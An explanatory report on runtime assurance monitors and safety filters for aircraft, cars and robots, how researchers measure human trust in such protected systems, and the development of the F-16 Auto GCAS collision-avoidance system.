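# Human trust in autonomous systems protected by runtime monitors

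## What a runtime monitor does and what calibrated trust means

A runtime monitor is a component that checks a system's state or commands against stated safety limits while the system operates. Some monitors only raise a warning. In a runtime assurance (RTA) architecture, the monitor can also have an unsafe command replaced or corrected before it takes effect. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists applications in road vehicles, fixed-wing aircraft, spacecraft, walking exoskeletons and robot arms, and notes that different fields have reinvented the idea under names such as emergency braking, sandboxing and active collision avoidance.

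Engineers use runtime assurance (RTA) mostly when they cannot verify the main controller by conventional means. Commercial aviation rules require stringent evidence about any failure more likely than roughly one in a billion flight hours, and a large neural network is usually too complex for any rigorous guarantee. With RTA, engineers verify a smaller monitor and its backup instead, and they can change the main controller later without repeating that work.

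A person who supervises, flies or rides in a machine with a runtime monitor still has to decide how far to trust it. The monitor changes how often the machine causes harm. It also changes what the person sees, since an intervention is a sign either that something was about to go wrong or that the monitor raised a false alarm. Whether people end up trusting such machines about as much as is warranted is still an open empirical question.

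### From proposed command to actual command

The primary controller, which may be a human pilot, a conventional autopilot or a learned policy, proposes a command. Before the command reaches the motors or control surfaces, the monitor checks whether it would keep the system safe. If it would, the command passes unaltered; otherwise, a backup controller or a safety filter supplies a different command, which is called an intervention. This cycle repeats, often many times a second. The operator interacts with the protected system as a whole, which consists of the primary controller, monitor and backup.

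A state counts as safe here only if no limit has been broken and some available command can still prevent a violation. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has hit nothing but cannot stop in time. The monitor has to keep the system in safe states. Some monitors use a region of such states that engineers computed in advance. Others simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step and trigger it when the simulated path comes too close to a limit. Both kinds intervene before the danger arrives, so an operator who sees only the present state may find the intervention premature.

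A runtime monitor can intervene in two main ways. The older is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. A high-performance controller runs the system until the monitor detects an approaching violation, and then a switch transfers full control to a simpler, high-assurance backup. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters works this way. Its backup rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up.

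The other way is to make the smallest change to the command that keeps the system safe. The car and wall show how. Choose units in which the hardest braking is −1 and the hardest acceleration +1, and let $d$ be the distance to the wall and $v$ the speed. The car needs a distance of $v^2/2$ to stop, so define the margin $h = 2d - v^2$. It is positive when there is room to spare and zero at the last moment when full braking still works. A function like $h$, under conditions that guarantee a usable command always exists, is a control barrier function. The filter solves

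$$\min_{u}\ (u - u_{\text{des}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha(h), \quad -1 \le u \le 1,$$

where $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command that the primary controller wants and $u$ the one that the car receives. The function $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and equals zero when $h$ does. So the margin may shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it runs down, and not at all once it is gone. A problem with a squared objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program, and a computer can solve a small one in about a millisecond.

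For the car the constraint reduces to $u \le \alpha(h)/(2v) - 1$. Suppose the driver holds the accelerator to the floor at speed 1, and take $\alpha(h) = h$. Three separate snapshots then look like this:

| Distance to wall | Margin $h$ | Driver's command | After a Simplex switch | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

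With the Simplex switch, a driver would notice nothing until the car braked fully, with the driver's foot still on the accelerator. Hobbs and colleagues note that passengers may find such interventions abrupt and unpleasant, and that the output can switch rapidly back and forth near the boundary. Designers often soften this by latching the backup, which means keeping it in control until some release condition is met. With the filter, the accelerator would first become much less responsive and the car would then begin to brake, well before it was close to the wall.

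The designer chooses how early the filter acts. With $\alpha(h) = 10h$, it would leave the driver's command unchanged in the first two rows and behave much like the switch. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, reduce the choice to a single parameter that sets how aggressively the filter intervenes. Adjusting it trades frequent small corrections against rare large ones, and a setting that suits the equipment may not suit the operator.

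Small corrections are also hard to count. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a person steered a humanoid robot towards one switch and then deliberately towards a neighbouring switch that it was not supposed to touch. The filter changed the operator's command in 8.45% of eligible control cycles in one configuration and 26.78% in another. At 50 cycles a second, the higher figure means an average of about 13 altered commands a second, and nobody would experience these as 13 interventions. The operator's headset showed which commands the filter had altered, because this can be hard to feel through the controls. Researchers comparing trust under the two designs therefore cannot assume that the operator noticed every intervention they count.

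### What the guarantee depends on

A filter of this kind can come with a mathematical proof that the system never leaves its safe set. The proof holds only if its premises are true, and an operator who is told the system is "provably safe" may not know what those premises are.

The monitor's guarantee depends on a correct model. The margin $h$ for the car assumes that full braking produces a deceleration of exactly 1, but on ice the deceleration will be lower. Hobbs and colleagues note that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid once the real system deviates significantly from that model. Engineers can allow for error by adding a disturbance term of bounded size and requiring the system to stay safe under every disturbance within the bound. That helps, but the guarantee then depends on real disturbances staying within the bound.

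The proof also assumes that the filter has the system's true state, not an estimate from noisy sensors. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) limits the usual result for barrier-function filters to "full-state, correct-model conditions". The guarantee weakens gradually as measurement errors grow. With the robust filter in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), the system is still guaranteed to stay inside the original safe set if the errors are small. Larger errors reduce this to a guarantee of staying inside an enlarged set, which may include states that the designer meant to exclude. A failed or frozen sensor is worse, and some designs add a separate monitor that stops the RTA from acting on stale data. The aircraft or robot then temporarily loses its protection, although it looks the same to the operator.

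Finally, the quadratic program must have a solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, point out that it may have none when the safety constraint conflicts with what the actuators can deliver. If the car is at distance 0.4 with speed 1, the margin is −0.2. The constraint then requires a command of −1.1, but the brakes can only deliver −1. A correct model and accurate sensors would have kept the car out of this state, but ice or a late distance reading could put it there.

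Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact test for the common case of one safety constraint and fixed limits on each actuator. If the constraint is $a^\top u \ge b$, and $M$ is the value of $a^\top u$ with every actuator at whichever limit raises it most, then a solution exists if and only if $b \le M$. For the stranded car, $b$ is 2.2 and $M$ is 2, so no solution exists. The test distinguishes a real lack of control authority from a numerical failure in the solver, which ordinary solvers do not always do. It covers only the present instant, so passing it does not ensure that a solution will exist a second later.

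Solver problems may well be rare. All 180 background solver calls in the humanoid robot experiment succeeded, taking about half a millisecond each on average, although that result is also compatible with a failure rate of one or two per cent. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for when the filter finds no solution, so even a system with a smooth filter may need to switch abruptly to the backup.

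### False alarms, misses and coverage

A false alarm is an intervention when no violation was imminent. A miss is a failure to act on a violation the monitor was built to prevent. Adjusting the trigger to reduce one generally increases the other, and the right balance depends on the machine. People put up with lift doors that reopen for no reason because the alternative is doors that close on someone. In a fighter aircraft, an unnecessary manoeuvre can ruin the mission, so the tolerable rate of false alarms is very low.

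A nuisance intervention is one that the operator judges unnecessary or too early. Many are false alarms, but some are not. If the filter brakes at a distance of 1 and the driver had intended to brake at 0.8, the driver is annoyed even though the monitor worked as designed. The distinction matters for trust because operators react to nuisance interventions, while engineers tend to report false alarms.

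Coverage is the set of hazards that the monitor is built to detect and prevent. Harm from outside that set does not count as a miss, so it does not affect the monitor's success rate. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing driving filters concentrate on collisions, staying on drivable road and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. They do not check whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, keep out of restricted regions or finish within its remaining budget. A car could therefore pass every safety check and still enter a restricted zone, without the monitor recording a failure.

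Coverage can also change from one mission to the next. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) includes a mock-up of an interface that lets spacecraft operators reorder safety constraints, change their values and switch individual ones off to suit the mission. This flexibility is useful, but operators can't assume that a monitor will give the same protection it gave on an earlier mission.

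### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Much of the field has adopted this definition. It includes vulnerability because a person with nothing at stake has no need to trust anything.

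Reliance is what the person does with the system, such as leaving it in control, overriding it, checking it or turning it off. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often intervene, so an operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or distrust it but use it because the workload is too high to do the job by hand. Leaving a monitor switched on therefore does not show that a pilot trusts it, especially if regulations forbid switching it off.

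*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers had no single agreed definition of appropriate trust and repeatedly confused it with appropriate reliance. An early study it describes, by Bauhs and Cooke (1994), shows why the distinction between trust and reliance matters. Information about an expert system helped users match their confidence to its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

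Trustworthiness is a property of the machine. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition that ties it to a system's actual competency, given how much authority the system has and what its actions could lead to. The same flight software may be trustworthy enough to point a camera but not to dock with a crewed station.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches a system's trustworthiness. Overtrust is trust that exceeds it, as on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene for 24 hours while a faulty automated navigation system carried the ship off course and aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of the system's trustworthiness. They cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so did not benefit from them.

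Calibration is one of three properties in their account of appropriate trust. Another is resolution, the degree to which trust changes as capability changes. Suppose a driving system's capability ranges from 40 in snow to 95 on a dry motorway, while a driver's trust, measured on the same scale, ranges only from 65 to 70. The driver's trust may look well calibrated when averaged over the year, but the driver overtrusts the system in snow and undertrusts it on the motorway.

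The remaining property is specificity, the degree to which trust is tied to the right part of the system or the right situation. Functional specificity means that a person trusts each function or mode according to what it can do, rather than trusting the whole system equally. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as the system's capability changes from moment to moment, for example when low sun blinds a camera. People who rely on a runtime monitor need a high degree of both, because it protects against particular hazards and stops protecting under particular conditions.

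Runtime monitors also give a person more things to trust. Trust in the primary controller concerns how well it performs unaided (when the controller is the pilot, this is self-confidence). Trust in the monitor concerns whether it acts on covered hazards and otherwise stays out of the way. Trust in the protected system concerns the outcome of the two together. The trust each deserves can differ widely. For example, a reckless controller with an excellent monitor might never crash but also never finish a job. A single correct intervention is evidence against the controller and in favour of the monitor. Its implications for the protected system depend on how often the controller gets into trouble that the monitor does not cover.

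### The arithmetic of partial coverage

To illustrate that last point with made-up numbers, suppose a hazard within the monitor's coverage arises in 1 mission in 100 and always causes harm unless the monitor stops it, which it does in 98% of cases. Suppose also that a hazard outside coverage causes harm in 1 mission in 500, and that the two hazards never coincide.

Without the monitor, harm occurs in 1% + 0.2% = 1.2% of missions. With it, the covered hazard causes harm in 1% × 0.02 = 0.02% of missions and the other hazard still causes harm in 0.2%, for a total of 0.22%. In 100,000 missions, harmful ones fall from 1,200 to 220, but 200 of those 220, about nine tenths, come from the hazard the monitor doesn't cover.

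Suppose an operator learns the 98% figure and applies it to every hazard. The operator then expects harm in 1.2% × 0.02 = 0.024% of missions, or 24 in 100,000, which is about a ninth of the true risk. The operator is right that the monitor stops 98% of what it was built to stop, but makes an error of functional specificity by extending that trust to the whole protected system.

Raising the monitor's success rate from 98% to 99.9% would reduce total harm only from 0.22% to 0.201%, whereas extending the original monitor to a quarter of the uncovered cases would reduce it to about 0.17%. An error in the opposite direction does even more harm. An operator who tires of nuisance interventions and switches the monitor off returns the risk to 1.2%, more than five times the risk with the monitor on.

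There are three competing views of how monitors affect trust. The first is that a monitor justifies trust, because it prevents real harm and people can learn that it does. The second is that it reduces trust, because every intervention interrupts the operator and draws attention to a fault in the controller or the monitor. The third is that it inflates trust, because people mistake protection against some hazards for protection against all of them.

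## How researchers measure trust in a protected system

Trust is an attitude, so researchers have to infer it. They can ask people about it during or after a task, watch how they use the machine, or record bodily signals such as heart rate. Researchers developed most of these methods for automation in general, and most instruments produce a single score. The operator of a protected system judges both a controller and a monitor, and a single score doesn't separate trust in one from trust in the other.

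### Questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire is a checklist of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People usually fill it in after a session or between blocks of a task, rating each statement on a seven-point scale. Some statements express trust, such as that the system is reliable or dependable, and others express distrust, such as that the system is deceptive or that the respondent is wary of it.

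Jian and colleagues started with words that people associate with trust and distrust. They asked participants to rate and compare the words, then sorted the words into 12 clusters and used those to write the checklist. In its entry *Trust in Automation* (2025), the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, scores this work at 46% against a list of good practices. Jian and colleagues never defined trust and had too few participants for the number of items they began with. They tested the words, but it is unclear whether they tested the finished statements.

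Jian and colleagues also concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, which would justify reversing the distrust items and adding all the items into one total. Later factor analyses mostly found two related factors. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025), a questionnaire validation with 1,485 participants, also found two factors. A single total can therefore hide a mixed attitude. For example, an operator might rate a protected system as highly dependable but still be wary of it, which would be reasonable if the monitor covers only some hazards.

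The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) came out of military testing. Porter and Fealing (2022) report in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* that the defence community already used automatic ground collision avoidance, but until recently researchers could gauge trust in it only by observing whether people relied on it. Four of TOAST's nine statements concern the respondent's understanding of the system, such as its limitations, and the other five concern the system's performance, such as its consistency. Its developers wanted to avoid statements that attribute intentions to simple machines, because these had irritated operators and produced poor data. In validation studies with military-affiliated and civilian participants, the answers fell into the two intended groups, and the scores predicted scores on related measures.

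The questionnaire items about understanding record only how well people think they understand the system. They seem relevant to runtime monitors because operators need to know what the monitor covers. But an operator who wrongly thinks the monitor stops every kind of collision could sincerely agree that they understand its limitations. A researcher would need a separate test of knowledge to catch the error.

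Researchers have used the third questionnaire, the Interdependent Trust for Humans and Automation Survey (I-THAu), with a real safety filter. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues put 28 people with a mean age of 23 in a flight simulator. Each played an intelligence analyst looking for armed ships while an automated pilot flew the aircraft. In some scenarios the automated pilot only followed waypoints, and in others a control barrier function kept the aircraft out of the ships' weapons range. Afterwards the participants rated their agreement with 11 statements on affective trust (roughly, how they felt about the automated pilot), general trust and structural trust. In the wider literature, structural trust usually means trust that rests on safeguards such as rules and guarantees.

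Participants were satisfied with the automated pilot's commitment and contribution, but a majority found it uncomfortable to work with, uncooperative and hard to interact with. They gave these answers only once, after the last scenario, and about the automated pilot as a whole, so the answers can't show how the filter affected trust. In the debrief interviews, most participants said that in real life they would trust the automated pilot with general navigation but would be reluctant to trust it with precise navigation close to enemy ships. A single trust score would not have shown this difference in trust between functions, known as functional specificity.

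A companion paper, *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues), measured trust by asking 27 participants four questions about the automated pilot's cooperation, support and contribution to their decisions. Someone could give high marks on all four to an assistant they would not trust with their life. Such variety in what gets measured is typical of the field. In a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, Razin and Feigh (2023) found many overlapping constructs and wide variation in how well the questionnaires had been validated.

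None of these questionnaires has a subscale for the monitor. A researcher could give the same items twice, once about the controller and once about the monitor, but that changes the instrument. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers the Jian checklist, warns that researchers easily undo a questionnaire's validation by altering its components. The split version would need its own validation. Even then, the answers would be meaningless if the operator could not tell which part of the system had acted.

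### Ratings during the task

A questionnaire at the end of a session can miss a sharp loss of trust that lasted two minutes. To capture such changes, *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS). The operator rates their trust in the software's recommendations from 1 (no trust) to 5 (total trust), and the current rating stays on the screen. The operator can raise, confirm or lower it with a key press at any time, and a prompt flashes 30 seconds after the last report. Researchers treat each rating as valid until the operator changes it, so they can match any action to the rating in effect at that moment.

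For the validation, the researchers recruited 31 adults and analysed data from 28, of whom 11 had served in the military and five had operated uncrewed aircraft. In four simulated missions of 12 minutes each, participants directed four or eight drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Software suggested flight paths, alternating every three minutes between good suggestions and poor ones that could send a drone through smoke or out of the search area. The researchers did not tell participants about this switching. Participants could read a set of suggestions before deciding (verification), accept it unread (compliance) or reject it unread.

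Participants verified 81% of the 841 sets. They rejected 96 sets unread and accepted only 23 unread. Their responses varied with their latest CONS rating ($\chi^2 = 42.71$, $p < .001$), and unread acceptance was more common when the rating was high. This supports CONS, but not very strongly, because the finding about compliance depends on those 23 cases and the test treated 749 responses from 28 people as independent.

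Ratings also varied with the quality of the advice. In the opening phase of a mission, they averaged 2.98 on a five-point scale with good suggestions and 2.66 with poor ones, a modest gap. Doubling the number of drones and enlarging the search area did not change the ratings, which had no meaningful correlation with performance. Participants ignored the prompts too often until a researcher reminded them aloud. A rating that stays at 4 for several minutes may therefore mean that the operator's trust was steady or that the operator forgot to update the rating.

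*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) then tried CONS in an F-16 simulator with 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 novices. Each participant flew the fighter and directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. The uncrewed aircraft pooled their sensor data into a confidence score for whether each radar track was a real target or a decoy, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. The experimenters made the scores accurate in some cases and misleading in others. After each decision, participants received a report on whether the decision had been right.

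CONS ratings averaged 3.82 in missions that Scielzo and Lin classed as having good or initially good recommendations, and 2.37 in the others. The gap is much wider than in the drone study, possibly because participants received explicit feedback on each decision and because the averages give extra weight to ratings entered soon after that feedback, when trust was most likely to have moved. The paper is also inconsistent about one mission, which the design table lists as having only inaccurate scores but the results section describes as starting well and counts among the good ones. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its exact size is uncertain.

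The same participants filled in a version of the Trust Perception Scale-HRI after each mission. People answering it estimate what percentage of the time a robot will be dependable, reliable, unresponsive and so on (HRI Scale Database, *Trust Perception Scale-HRI*, 2024). A combined score from the positive items correlated with CONS at $r = 0.59$. The two measures therefore shared about a third of their variance, which suggests a common attitude but is far too little to treat them as interchangeable.

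The questionnaire score correlated with correct identification of targets ($r = 0.41$) and with following recommendations ($r = 0.48$), but CONS had no significant relationship with either. Scielzo and Lin claim in their discussion that both measures were related to performance, but their results support this only for the questionnaire.

Neither CONS study included a runtime monitor. Participants rated advice they were free to ignore, whereas a monitor acts without the operator's approval. A researcher who used CONS with a protected system would have to tell operators whether to rate the controller, the monitor or the two together, and then check that they followed the instruction.

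Live ratings also take attention away from the task. Researchers can avoid this by having people rate their trust afterwards from recordings, as in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025). Three test engineers and two test pilots reviewed cockpit video and flight data from a test campaign they had conducted between 2021 and 2023, and reported how their trust had changed on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives a detailed trust curve without disturbing the flight. But the raters already knew how each flight had ended, so a manoeuvre that worried them at the time may look harmless in the recording. Researchers can also combine live and later ratings. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021), drivers in a simulator periodically recorded their trust with buttons on the steering wheel and rated statements about safety and reliability after the drive.

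### Behaviour

Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they often use reliance as a proxy, as *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) notes. A computer can log every override without interrupting the operator, and the measure doesn't depend on operators' answers, which may overstate their trust. But trust is only one of the reasons people rely on a system or override it.

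Hartzler and colleagues explain part of the gap between operators' questionnaire answers and their behaviour. Questionnaires mostly measure beliefs about how trustworthy a system is, while behaviour also depends on the risk and on the operator's confidence in doing the job unaided. The timing also differs, since a log records the moment of decision and a questionnaire usually comes later. A weak correlation between the two measures therefore does not by itself show that either is faulty.

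Overrides are the most obvious behaviour to count. In the optionally piloted aircraft, a pilot took over from the automation during taxiing because he was impatient with its gentle driving. A simple count would record that takeover as distrust, although he had no doubts about safety. A few participants in the maritime simulator also kept overriding the automated pilot because they preferred to choose the search pattern themselves.

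In a protected system, it also matters which part the operator overrides. In the collision-avoidance mode that Agbeyibor and colleagues describe, a participant could click on a new waypoint at any time, and the aircraft would fly there while still avoiding the ships. The click replaced the controller's plan but left the filter in place. Someone who trusted the filter completely might click more often, because the filter made a careless choice of route less dangerous. Counting those clicks as distrust in the protected system would be a mistake, since they would reflect trust in the filter.

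How often operators verify suggestions depends heavily on their workload. Participants in the first CONS study had time to read most of the suggestions, and Hartzler and colleagues attribute the high rate of verification to a fairly low workload. When the work is harder, checking a suggestion means neglecting something else, so the choice to check is better evidence about trust. When the workload is overwhelming, operators accept suggestions they do not trust because they cannot check them. Compliance logs are therefore most informative at an intermediate workload, and researchers cannot treat compliance rates from a quiet shift and a frantic one as comparable measures of trust.

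People may also comply because they have been ordered to. Under the rules of engagement in the F-16 simulator, participants were to treat a high confidence score as a recommendation to attack. A pilot who followed the score may have trusted it or may just have followed the rules. Scielzo and Lin let participants examine each uncrewed aircraft's sensor data. In such a set-up, recording who checked the data before complying would help to distinguish trust from obedience.

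Disabling the monitor is a crude measure of distrust. An operator may do it once in a session or never, and may do it only for a particular manoeuvre that the monitor would block, while trusting the monitor for everything else. Leaving the monitor on is also little evidence of trust.

Researchers can also measure how long people spend watching the machine, on the theory that people watch a machine less when they trust it. Agbeyibor and colleagues tracked participants' eyes and found no significant difference in where they looked with the filter on and off. When the task load increased, participants spent more time looking at the control station. But that display also showed the ships they had to classify, so the time included both supervising the automated pilot and doing their own work. To measure monitoring, a researcher would need to know which part of the display a person was using and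 why.

### Physiology

Bodily signals might let researchers track trust continuously without asking people questions or requiring deliberate actions from them. Researchers usually measure heart rate, pupil size and skin conductance, which rises with small amounts of sweat. All three respond to stress and mental effort, which researchers hope change along with trust.

Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2019), in *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving*, recorded such signals from 19 students in a moving-base driving simulator. Each student completed 16 three-minute drives in rain or sunshine. In half of the drives they could take over, and in the other half the car ignored their controls. Each drive contained four hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. An alarm sounded for every hazard or for none, and in some drives it also sounded once when there was no hazard. The alarms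 warned the driver but did not change the car's behaviour, so the study did not test interventions.

Participants used buttons on the steering wheel to raise or lower a trust rating from 1 to 5. The rating started at 3 for automated driving, and the software fixed it at 0 when a participant took over. This coding equates reliance with trust, so a driver who took over for fun would receive the same 0 as one who feared a crash.

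Average trust was 3.51 when all the alarms worked and 3.18 when none sounded, a significant difference. Weather had no significant effect on trust, but pupil size and the number of peaks in skin conductance varied with it. Heart-rate variability did not respond to the type of alarm, even though trust did. Lighting may explain the pupil result, because pupils widen in dim light and a rainy scene may well be darker than a sunny one. Sheng and colleagues left the relationship between the signals and trust to future work.

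They also searched the trust ratings with signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating when things happen in a recording. One of their formulas was, in essence,

$$\Diamond\big(\text{false alarm} \wedge \Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\text{trust decrease}\big).$$

The symbol $\Diamond$ means "at some point", and the subscript limits this to the next 10 seconds. A drive satisfies the formula if a false alarm occurs and the rating falls within the next 10 seconds. An average over the whole drive would not show this brief fall, since a later recovery can cancel it out.

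After a false alarm, trust fell in 38 of 151 drives and rose in 28. After a missing alarm, it fell in 51 of 76 drives (67%) and rose in 39. By comparison, it fell in 51% of the 228 drives in which alarms sounded for the hazards. Trust could rise and fall several times during a drive with four hazards, so these figures do not isolate the effect of a single alarm. The average time to change a rating ranged from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds in estimates for four participants, based on only 25 drives. A researcher who pairs a heartbeat with the rating at the same instant may therefore be pairing it with an attitude from several seconds earlier.

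Later work has not settled the matter. Scielzo and Lin fitted participants with wristbands, but experimenter error and interference from the simulator's metal shell destroyed much of the data, leaving usable heart data only for the pilots. The pilots' heart rate in the 30 seconds before and after a feedback report differed from their heart rate during the rest of the mission. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Pilots also learned during those periods whether they had hit or missed a real target, which could have affected their heart rate regardless of what they thought of the software.

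The sensors can work outside the laboratory. In *Physiological and Subjective Responses of Pilots during Advanced Air Mobility Flight Testing*, Monk, Fettrow and colleagues (2024) used a chest-worn monitor and a sensor that tracks blood oxygen in the brain during flight tests of automated systems. Interpreting the signals is harder. Agbeyibor and colleagues cite a warning by Napoli and colleagues that models which classify mental states from such data are limited by small samples, large differences between people and uncertainty about the true state. One early model classified trust from gaze patterns, with CONS ratings as the correct answers. Such a model could spare operators from entering ratings, but it would also learn the errors in the ratings used to train it.

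### One invented session, scored three ways

In an invented session, an operator supervises a drone for 20 minutes as it inspects a bridge. The drone's software plans the route, and a runtime monitor stops the drone if it gets too close to the bridge. The operator enters a trust rating from 1 to 5 every two minutes, and the software logs each time the operator changes the planned route.

| Minutes | What happens | Live ratings | Overrides |
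|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | The operator is behind schedule and chooses shorter routes | 4, 4, 4 | 5 |
| 6–12 | The monitor stops the drone near a cable; a radio call then occupies the operator | 2, 2, 3 | 0 |
| 12–20 | The inspection continues without trouble | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 1 |

After landing, the operator fills in a nine-item questionnaire with a seven-point scale. The four items on understanding average 3.5 and the five on performance average 6.2, so the overall mean is 5.0.

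According to the override count, trust was lowest in the first six minutes and recovered completely after the monitor stopped the drone. The live ratings show almost the reverse, with high trust during the overrides and a sharp fall after the stop. The questionnaire gives a fairly favourable overall score and does not show the fall, although its low score for understanding suggests that the operator is unsure what the monitor will do.

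In this case the operator made the overrides because of the schedule, and made none after the stop because of the radio call. A researcher with only the log would have misread both. The live rating tracks the operator's attitude more closely, but a 2 after the stop could mean that the operator had lost trust in the software that flew towards the cable, or in the monitor, which seemed to react late or for no reason. The researcher would have to ask about each of them separately. Even then, the researcher could not tell from the answers whether a 2 was too low, because that depends on how well the drone and its monitor perform near cables.

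## The case that a monitor earns justified trust

Engineers who work on runtime assurance ask what evidence could justify trusting a controller that is too complex to verify, and look for that evidence outside the controller. Hobbs and colleagues define assurance as justified confidence that a system works as intended, based on evidence generated during development. Engineers can generate far more of this evidence for a simple monitor and backup than for a large neural network.

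The monitor's decision depends on the command and the state of the system, not on how the controller chose the command. If the monitor works and its assumptions hold, the system stays within the limit whatever the controller proposes. A person can therefore trust the system to stay within that limit without understanding the controller.

This is a reason to trust the protected system with the hazards that the monitor covers, but not to trust the controller with anything else. Hobbs and colleagues expect RTA to add to confidence in a system's safety, though they still want some confidence in the primary controller.

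The reasoning also does not show whether people with good grounds to trust the system will trust it, or whether they will trust it to the right degree. The engineers' best evidence on this comes from Auto GCAS, which entered service on the F-16 in 2014.

### How Auto GCAS came about

Auto GCAS is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. This often happens because the pilot is disoriented or has passed out under high acceleration. The Air Force Research Laboratory, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes.

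Development took three decades. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues) dates the first version to 1984. That version sensed the ground with a radar altimeter and worked in only part of the F-16's flight envelope. Engineers switched to a digital terrain map between 1990 and 1992. By 1996 the Air Force had no more money for the project, and the team found a partner in Sweden.

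Accident statistics drove the decision to put the system into service. In 2003 the Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents, and Pete Mapes, an Air Force colonel who was both a pilot and a physician, reviewed the programme. In Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article, Mapes recalls that the study he received "did not have denominators". He collected the flying hours needed to turn accident counts into rates. The business case that followed in 2005–06 found that the rate of controlled flight into terrain had not changed despite numerous ground warning systems, and that fighter aircraft could meet the target only with Auto GCAS.

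The finished software locates the aircraft on the terrain map and repeatedly simulates the recovery manoeuvre from there. When the simulated path, with some margin for error, touches the terrain, the software takes control and flies the recovery. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

### Why avoiding collisions came last

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the designers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collision. Putting collision avoidance last seems odd for such a system.

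Hobbs and colleagues list what the higher requirements meant in practice. To do no harm, the recovery must never leave the aircraft uncontrollable, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it. The system stays inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. It also stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed and when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. To avoid impeding the pilot, it does not act during landing, and the pilot can turn it off.

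Each of these exclusions reduces coverage. A pilot flying too slowly for the manoeuvre is not protected from hitting the ground, so another requirement is that the system tell the pilot this.

The ranking makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. As an invented example, suppose one design prevents 98% of crashes while it is on, but interferes so often that pilots leave it on for only 60% of their flying. It would prevent about 59% of crashes overall. A design that interferes less, prevents 90% of crashes while it is on, and stays on for 95% of flying would prevent about 86% overall.

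Hobbs and colleagues consider the order of the requirements critical to the system's acceptance. They also say that a pilot in a study of the system's development and deployment thought a single false fly-up (a recovery when no collision was imminent) would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. This is one pilot's prediction, reported second-hand, but it explains why the designers cared so much about timing.

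### The 1.5-second criterion

To keep the monitor from acting too early, the engineers measured in flight when pilots who could see the ground coming would pull up on their own. Hobbs and colleagues date the study to 1995, while Niedober and colleagues place the flights in 1997. Pilots flew towards terrain at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began a hard recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing and their own anxiety, which helped the engineers spot runs where a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

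Earlier work had defined nuisance by height above the ground. The new measure was the time available, the number of seconds left before a maximum-performance recovery would only just clear the terrain. Height is a poor guide because the height needed to recover varies so much with the steepness of the dive. At 400 knots, an aircraft in a 10-degree dive descends about 54 metres in 1.5 seconds, but in a 60-degree dive it descends about 267 metres and then needs far more height to pull out. A trigger height that suits the shallow dive would be much too low for the steep one.

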